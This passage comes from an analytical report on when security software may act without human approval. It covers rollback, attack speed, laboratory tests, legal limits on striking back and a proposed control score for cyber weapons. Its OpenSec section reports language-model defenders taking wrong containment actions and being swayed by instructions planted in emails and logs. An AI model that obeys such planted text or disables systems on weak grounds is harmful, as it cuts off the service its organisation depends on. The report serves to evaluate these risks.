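| Tier 3, without authorisation, at night with slow on-call staff | 30% | Yes | 0.91 |

The simplest solution is to classify a playbook by its most harmful step. The organisation could also split the playbook, so that the software isolates the server immediately but asks before freezing the service account. Splitting would not have kept the customers' service running, because isolating the server alone interrupted it. Under the sample envelope, a customer-facing server was unsuitable for automatic isolation even without a migration.

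It is also unclear when the two people must give their approval. The definition of s₂ describes an automatic action that people authorise in advance and review afterwards. But in another of the paper's scenarios, software revokes every account's credentials after a clock error makes valid sign-in codes fail, and Kang and colleagues fault it for escalating to a person only after acting. An action is no longer automatic if two people must approve each use at the time, but if they can approve a whole class of actions months earlier, they may know nothing about the clock error. Approval at the time is the better rule for an action as broad as revoking every account, and Kang and colleagues would remove that action from the software's default authority. For doubtful cases, they suggest milder responses, such as limiting the rate of sign-ins or asking users for further proof of identity.

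### What a rollback leaves undone

A rollback restores the system but doesn't undo the harm caused by the outage. Customers may have missed a payment deadline, or a hospital may have postponed an operation. SecODD's measure of recovery time also leaves out part of the outage, because it starts when staff begin the rollback. If nobody notices a mistaken isolation for 50 minutes and the rollback takes 10, users lose the service for an hour, but the recorded recovery time is 10 minutes. Organisations should measure recovery time from when the software acts.

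A time limit on the action also helps. Microsoft's automatic device isolation, still on trial in May 2026, applies only to managed workstations and ends after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Security staff can end it earlier, and Microsoft keeps the isolated device connected to the security services they need. The time limit ends a mistaken isolation even if nobody notices the mistake, but if the alarm was correct and nobody has dealt with it, the attacker may regain access when the isolation ends.

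A failure in security software can spread widely. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions detected at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with available data. It identifies 239 affected services with a direct role in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to records and scans. Of the hospital services with measured recovery times, about 58% were back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than 48.

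No software had decided to contain an attack that day, so the outage is not evidence of how often automatic responses go wrong. Tully and colleagues measured whether services were reachable from the internet, not whether patients came to harm. But the outage is good evidence that the word "reversible" can be misleading, because the fault could be repaired only if staff visited each affected computer. An isolation command that also cut off the tools for reversing it would create the same problem.

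*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, gives more direct but less reliable evidence of harm. It includes social media posts that describe broken paging and door-access systems preventing life-saving care. Attackers caused those failures, but a mistaken defensive response that disabled the same systems could have the same effect, and restoring them later would not help a patient who had died.

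Failing to act can be irreversible as well, because no rollback recovers data that thieves have copied. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *A* the net loss that containment would prevent, and *F* the loss from an unnecessary outage. Containment is worthwhile on average if

p × A > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (A + F).

Suppose containing an attack would prevent a loss of $2 million and a false alarm would cost $20,000. The software should then act if the chance of a real attack exceeds about 1%. If a false alarm would also cost $2 million, the threshold rises to 50%. Quick rollback justifies more automatic action because it reduces the loss from a false alarm. But this calculation needs both losses in the same unit, and there is no agreed unit for comparing stolen records with a risk to a patient's life.

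Ghanem's test of "tolerable" time works better here than a fixed limit on recovery time, because an organisation can tolerate an hour without its staff newsletter but not an hour without its emergency telephone line. The test does not specify who decides what is tolerable, and a company may accept an outage that its customers or patients would not. A sensible start is to follow the FBI's advice and ask the person who runs a service what must keep working, test a protective measure, and then check that an ordinary task such as paying a bill still works.

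### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Network defence and autonomous weapons share a problem: people must grant authority before they know the facts. SecODD's limits on assets, times and responses resemble limits on a weapon's targets, duration and effects. Both sets of limits depend on the system correctly recognising what it detects. Software that misclassifies a migration as ransomware makes the same kind of error as a weapon that misclassifies a bulldozer as a tank.

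Network defenders should adopt one limit from the CCW experts' draft, the cap on the number of attacks. SecODD's four sets don't limit the number of actions, so an envelope that permits software to isolate one laptop also permits it to isolate 5,000, one after another. Kang and colleagues notice this gap in their locked-accounts scenario, and the envelope itself should include a cap. Software that had to stop for human approval after ten isolations might let a fast attack spread further, but it could not shut down a company because of one bad rule.

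The most serious difference between network defence and lethal weapons is that a killing cannot be reversed. Software can release a laptop it isolated by mistake, and the owner loses perhaps an afternoon's work. SecODD's duty to rehearse a rollback has no equivalent for a lethal weapon. The success of letting software act first and correcting it later therefore cannot justify an army in letting a weapon attack people. The army would need much stronger evidence before the attack, such as evidence from the advance planning Devitt proposes.

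Network defenders also know their own systems better than an army knows a battlefield. A company can list its computers, rehearse on them and learn from repeated false alarms. An army can survey an area before an attack, but the enemy will not cooperate in a rehearsal there and will move. When it is unclear whether to act, a weapon that attacks people can often hold fire without adding to the danger, whereas security software that waits may let a theft continue. Missile defence is more like security software in this respect, because waiting can get the crew killed.

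Ghanem wrote the framework for software and accepts that physical systems need separate treatment. Its criteria would normally require approval of each planned attack on people, because the harm is grave and permanent. The exception for urgent, verifiable actions would weaken that protection, which is another reason to insist on reversibility. Directive 3000.09's exemption for jamming meets the reversibility test fairly well, because the effects of jamming usually end when the operator switches it off, although damage from any aircraft crash in the meantime would be permanent.

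A machine's freedom to act should therefore depend more on the harm it could do than on whether people call it a weapon. Isolating a hospital's monitoring system may deserve more human scrutiny than shooting down a drone over the sea. Defenders also lack detailed knowledge of systems outside their own network. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper on protecting energy systems, warns that autonomous defensive measures can have consequences across borders and contribute to escalation. The owner of one network cannot reverse those effects.

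## Test results in cyber defence, and action outside one's own network

Whether security software should act without human approval depends on how fast attacks move and how often the software is wrong. Evidence about speed comes mainly from real intrusions, and evidence about errors mainly from simulations and laboratory tests.

### How fast attacks moved in 2026

Criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025 to move beyond the first system they entered, and the fastest case that CrowdStrike (2026) recorded took 27 seconds. AI agents can keep up this pace throughout an intrusion. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an agent that CrowdStrike traced inside an Argentine healthcare organisation. When the network's defences blocked its first attempt, the agent switched tactics within 29 seconds and attacked the server that manages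 user accounts. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five scrambled passwords. In July another agent completed an attack on an Amazon decoy system in under 13 minutes.

These striking cases are not typical. Rapid7, another security company, says human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reports an intrusion that took most of a working day even with the help of agents.

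The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, published its response times after attackers broke into its ticketing system in September and let AI agents run the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Better detection could have saved at most 19 minutes, while allowing software to isolate the ticketing server could have saved many hours, provided that the institute could manage without the server for a day. A company with security staff on duty would gain less, because its staff would not have to assemble in person first, as the institute's volunteers did.

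### Software against human defenders

In a laboratory test, automated defenders did more damage than the attack. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes 134 two-hour trials that Swedish researchers ran on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker tried to take over machines, and in some trials simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. It was penalised for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine the defender itself had disabled, with larger penalties for more important machines.

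The researchers compared a program that reacted to every relevant alert with two programs that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. One of these two had trained on alerts that contained deliberate errors. Five people experienced in reading security logs did the same job using the same two commands. The table gives the average costs when simulated employees were present.

| Defender | Focused attacker: cost of attack | Focused attacker: cost of defence | Wide-ranging attacker: cost of attack | Wide-ranging attacker: cost of defence |
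|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Trained on accurate alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Against the focused attacker, all three programs limited the attack better than the people did, but the penalties for the programs' own responses were five to 14 times as high as the people's. Doing nothing scored better overall than all three programs and about as well as the people. Against the wide-ranging attacker, doing nothing led to a high penalty. The program trained with false alerts did better, but its total penalty was still three times the people's.

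Five people are too few for a precise comparison, and the results depend on how heavily the researchers weighted lost service. The defenders also had no command to restore a machine, so a mistaken shutdown kept counting against them until the trial ended. Software with a rehearsed rollback should do better. The test is therefore stronger evidence against automatic shutdowns that nobody reverses than against the reversible containment SecODD would allow.

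Nyberg and colleagues also found unexpected side effects. Their original blocking command cut off a machine's security sensor along with its other traffic, so the defender could no longer detect activity on it. Another command removed user accounts, but the attacker usually captured the main administrator's account, and removing that broke the machine. The researchers changed the blocking command and dropped the one that removed accounts. A company that skipped such tests might discover these faults during an attack.

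### Language models and fixed rules

Language models can investigate an alert in ways a fixed rule cannot, but they may also act too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models, all since superseded, on 40 simulated incidents each. Whenever a model acted, it correctly identified the real threat. But the models also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model.

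Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a mistake in 45% of incidents, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2, mostly because it acted less often. It contained something in only 62.5% of incidents, while GPT-5.2 did so in all of them. When Sonnet did act, it made a mistake 72% of the time (0.45 / 0.625).

Attackers can exploit this readiness. Barnes planted instructions in the emails and logs that the models had to read. The most effective kind, written to fit the context, influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. An attacker might therefore be able to get the model defending a company's network to disable one of the company's own servers.

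Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, avoid this danger by giving the language model no authority. Their system is meant for schools and universities. Fixed rules assign each alert a level of risk, which determines who decides:

- *High risk:* the software may contain the threat at once if policy and safety checks allow it.
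- *Medium risk:* an administrator must approve any containment.
- *Low risk:* the software watches the source, and repeated activity can raise the level.

The paper does not give the numerical cut-offs, which the researchers chose for the experiment rather than derived from a school's traffic. The software checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time just before it acts. If a crash interrupts a response and the software cannot confirm what it did, it puts the incident on hold for a person instead of repeating the action.

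The researchers fed simulated alerts to a prototype on one computer. The rules gave the intended result in all 30 cases at or near a cut-off, and the system handled 100 queued events without creating duplicate tasks or unwanted blocks. A separate comparison ran ten invented cases three times each. Fixed rules with prepared reference notes met the scoring criteria in all 30 runs. With a small language model added, only 18 runs met the criteria, and the system took 38 seconds longer on average. A larger model might have done better, especially on unfamiliar alerts, which the test did not include.

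These results show that the software follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good. The risk levels also measure the threat more than the harm the response could do. For example, a severe alert may come from an address that a whole computer laboratory shares, and blocking that address would disconnect every student there. The list of protected addresses prevents this only if someone has added the laboratory's address to it.

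### Sentinel-RL's results

*SENTINEL-RL* is the September 2026 design that pairs each action with a reversal script and tries it first on a copy of the network. Its tests used 58 days of real traffic recorded at Los Alamos National Laboratory, including attacks that a test team staged. When one computer makes 25 sign-ins within ten seconds, the software examines that computer's connections and decides which evidence to collect. It needs support from at least two sources before it can reach a verdict. A language model then explains the result to an analyst.

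On eight days of data it had not trained on, the software found 87% of the real attacks, and 91% of the attacks it reported were real. Results could be much worse on a live network, where real attacks are rare among alerts. If half the test cases were attacks, the software wrongly flagged about 8.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if only ten of 1,000 alerts were real, it would find about nine of them and raise about 85 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten of its reports would be wrong.

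The median time from the first warning to a recommendation was 6.3 seconds. The paper's summary says this includes human approval, but the stages it lists total 6.3 seconds without any time for a person to decide. The paper also contradicts itself about approval. One passage requires a person to approve every change to the network, while another lets the software take reversible measures alone after a second program has checked them.

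The paper reports no measurements of the reversal scripts or the trial runs. Its results therefore support using Sentinel-RL to find suspicious sign-ins quickly, but do not yet show that it can contain them safely.

### Why attackers' software has more freedom

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems built on language models. It classed 39 of the offensive systems (83%) as fully autonomous, but only five of the defensive ones (14%). By its count, all the offensive systems and 86% of the defensive ones could carry out at least some actions themselves, while 17% of the offensive systems and 86% of the defensive ones kept a human approval step.

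The 86% figure for defensive action is probably too high. Shahriar and colleagues sorted systems into four levels of autonomy and counted every system above the lowest, including 15 "copilots" that mainly assist a person. Only 15 of the 35 defensive systems (43%) were classed as carrying out part or all of a job independently, compared with 44 of the 47 offensive ones (94%).

The survey attributes the difference between offensive and defensive agents partly to technical ability and partly to how much risk is acceptable. An offensive agent that fails in a test environment wastes some computing time, while a defensive agent that isolates the wrong server can halt a business's operations. The survey covers research systems, so it does not show how much authority companies grant agents in practice, but it cites a study which found that working security teams used language models mostly as assistants.

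### Outages outside the laboratory

Automatic responses have caused outages even without an AI agent. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software caused it to flag an essential Windows XP file as a virus and quarantine it. Computers at businesses, hospitals and universities restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025 also began with a false detection.

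An error rate cannot be calculated from either case, because nobody has published a matching count of correct responses. Both cases suggest that the supplier should release new detection rules to a few customers first. Even if each company limits its own software to ten isolations an hour, a faulty rule that reaches 10,000 companies could isolate 100,000 computers in that hour.

### When a response reaches other people's systems

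Some defenders want to disable the computer an attack comes from, or delete stolen files from it. This is much riskier than blocking the computer's traffic, because attackers often work through machines that belong to someone else. The address in a log may lead to a clinic's infected router, and disabling the router would harm the clinic while the attacker moved to another machine.

Tracing an attacker involves several steps, and investigators can get any of them wrong. If they are 90% sure of each of three steps and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. Attackers may also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated code used by North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack.

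Even a correctly identified source of an attack may be a computer that many people share. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over internet domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using to control infected computers. The court's approval did not prevent a technical error that cut off legitimate customers as well as the criminals Microsoft meant to block. No-IP said that millions of people lost service.

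A defender also has no backup of a stranger's server and cannot rehearse restoring it, so whether the action is reversible is a guess.

### What the law allows

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access or damage someone else's computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar prohibition. The American law has no general exception for victims who strike back, though it exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A company may therefore block an attacker's address or set up decoys on its own network, but it generally may not break into the attacker's server, even to delete its own stolen files.

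International law allows an injured state, but not a company, to respond to another state's breach of its obligations with *countermeasures*, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the other state comply. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must be proportionate, not involve force, and be reversible as far as possible. The injured state should normally first call on the other to stop, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

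A state bears the risk of blaming the wrong government, because a countermeasure against an innocent state is unlawful. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a government is responsible for what its own agencies do, whether a person or a machine performed the act. Under the International Court of Justice's test, a state is responsible for private hackers only if it had "effective control" over the operation. Paying and equipping a group, or even choosing its targets, is not enough.

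Software that strikes back within seconds may identify which computer sent the malicious traffic, but it cannot establish whether a government controlled the operation. A state facing grave and imminent danger can sometimes plead *necessity*, which does not require proof of who was responsible. But the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. These conditions make necessity a poor basis for a standing order to an automatic system. Such a system could also draw two governments into a fight that neither chose.

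During an armed conflict, the laws of war apply too. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding guide to law in cyberspace, reports that its experts disagreed about whether disabling a system without physical damage counts as an "attack". If it doesn't, some rules that protect civilians from attacks may not cover it.

### Removing malware under a warrant

Courts have approved a narrower way to reach into private computers. Since 2016, American rules of criminal procedure have allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used this authority on hundreds of email servers running Microsoft Exchange. Intruders had left "web shells" on the servers, small programs that allowed remote control. The FBI copied each web shell as evidence, then sent a command through it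 that made the server delete the shell.

The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the intruders in, or search for other malware. This left the servers open to another attack, but it kept the operation small. Deleting one known file is much less likely to break a server than installing an update on a machine that nobody at the FBI has examined.

An operation announced in January 2024 went slightly further. The FBI deleted malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their activity, and blocked the routers from communicating with the machines that controlled them. It had tested the commands on the relevant router models. Owners could undo the block by restarting the router, but this could expose it to reinfection.

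These warrants resemble Ghanem's action envelope. Someone outside the operation approves in advance a specific action against a specific kind of malicious file, and software can then repeat it on hundreds of machines. But the machines' owners have not consented, and many learn of the operation only afterwards. The judge also hears only the government's account of the technical risks. It would help if an independent expert tested the commands for the court.

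A warrant takes time to prepare, so it suits malware that remains on computers for weeks better than an attack that is over in an hour. An American judge also cannot give the FBI legal authority in another country, so the FBI would normally need help from the local authorities to deal with servers abroad.

### A numerical threshold for cyber weapons

In October 2026 Nayak and colleagues proposed measuring human control over autonomous cyber weapons, which they define as state systems that choose their own targets and actions without a person approving each one. Reviewers would give a weapon five scores from 0 to 1:

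- *U*, how well the state understands its behaviour;
- *P*, how well the state can predict its targets;
- *O*, whether an operator can override it;
- *T*, how much time there is to intervene;
- *A*, whether outsiders can audit its actions afterwards.

The total is

MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.

The weapon must reach a threshold that depends on π, the probability that its most civilian-like target really is civilian, and *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm:

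MHC* = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R).

With *R* set at 15, the threshold is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and it rises to 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues chose the weights and *R* for illustration, and no court has adopted them.

Eleven past operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66. The highest score went to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain lasting access to American infrastructure. It is a doubtful example, because Microsoft described the campaign in 2023 as relying almost entirely on manual work by the intruders. A hypothetical, carefully supervised defensive system scored 0.91, above the threshold of 0.875, but three copies of a language model scored it separately at 0.80 to 0.82. They also scored every real operation far below the threshold. Their close agreement is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable, since copies of one model are likely to make the same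 mistakes.

Three invented cases test whether the total can replace a legal judgement.

| Case | Score | Threshold | Result | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect control; target certainly civilian | 1.00 | 0.98 | Pass | The law forbids attacking it |
| Perfect except for an override score of 0.6; π = 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.875 | Pass | Depends on the target and the expected harm |
| Every score 0.3; target certainly military | 0.30 | 0.28 | Pass | Depends on whether it spreads to civilian systems |

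The formula's most serious flaw is how it handles civilian targets. It requires a higher score when the target is civilian, but the law prohibits attacking such a target. Good control makes the attack more precise but doesn't make it lawful.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that high scores elsewhere compensate for the override's 0.6. That score is only slightly better than 0.5, which on their scale means that a stop command depends on a link that may be unavailable. They therefore also require each score to meet its own minimum. Any weapon that meets all five minimums automatically reaches the required total, so the total adds nothing to the decision to approve it.

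*R* has a different fault. The legal rule of proportionality sets no such ratio, and the formula turns whatever ratio is chosen into a required score for the override. A stop button can limit harm, but it does not show that an attack justified the harm it was expected to cause. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian tax software in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Judging such an operation requires forecasting where the software will spread, and none of the five scores measures how much harm it would do.

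The proposed treaty wording could weaken existing law. It would excuse a state when a weapon that had passed the threshold caused harm by acting outside its programmed limits. Under the current rules on state responsibility, a state generally remains responsible when one of its agencies exceeds its instructions. A weapon acting outside its limits is also the kind of failure that human control should prevent.

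Defensive software that must respond within seconds may leave nobody time to override it, so it scores badly even if it only isolates computers on its owner's network. Nayak and colleagues suggest that such systems may need a separate threshold with more weight on prediction and audit. Lawyers reviewing a new system could still use the five questions, requiring written evidence for each answer and rejecting a weapon that failed any question. They would have to decide separately whether the target was lawful and how much harm the operation was likely to do.
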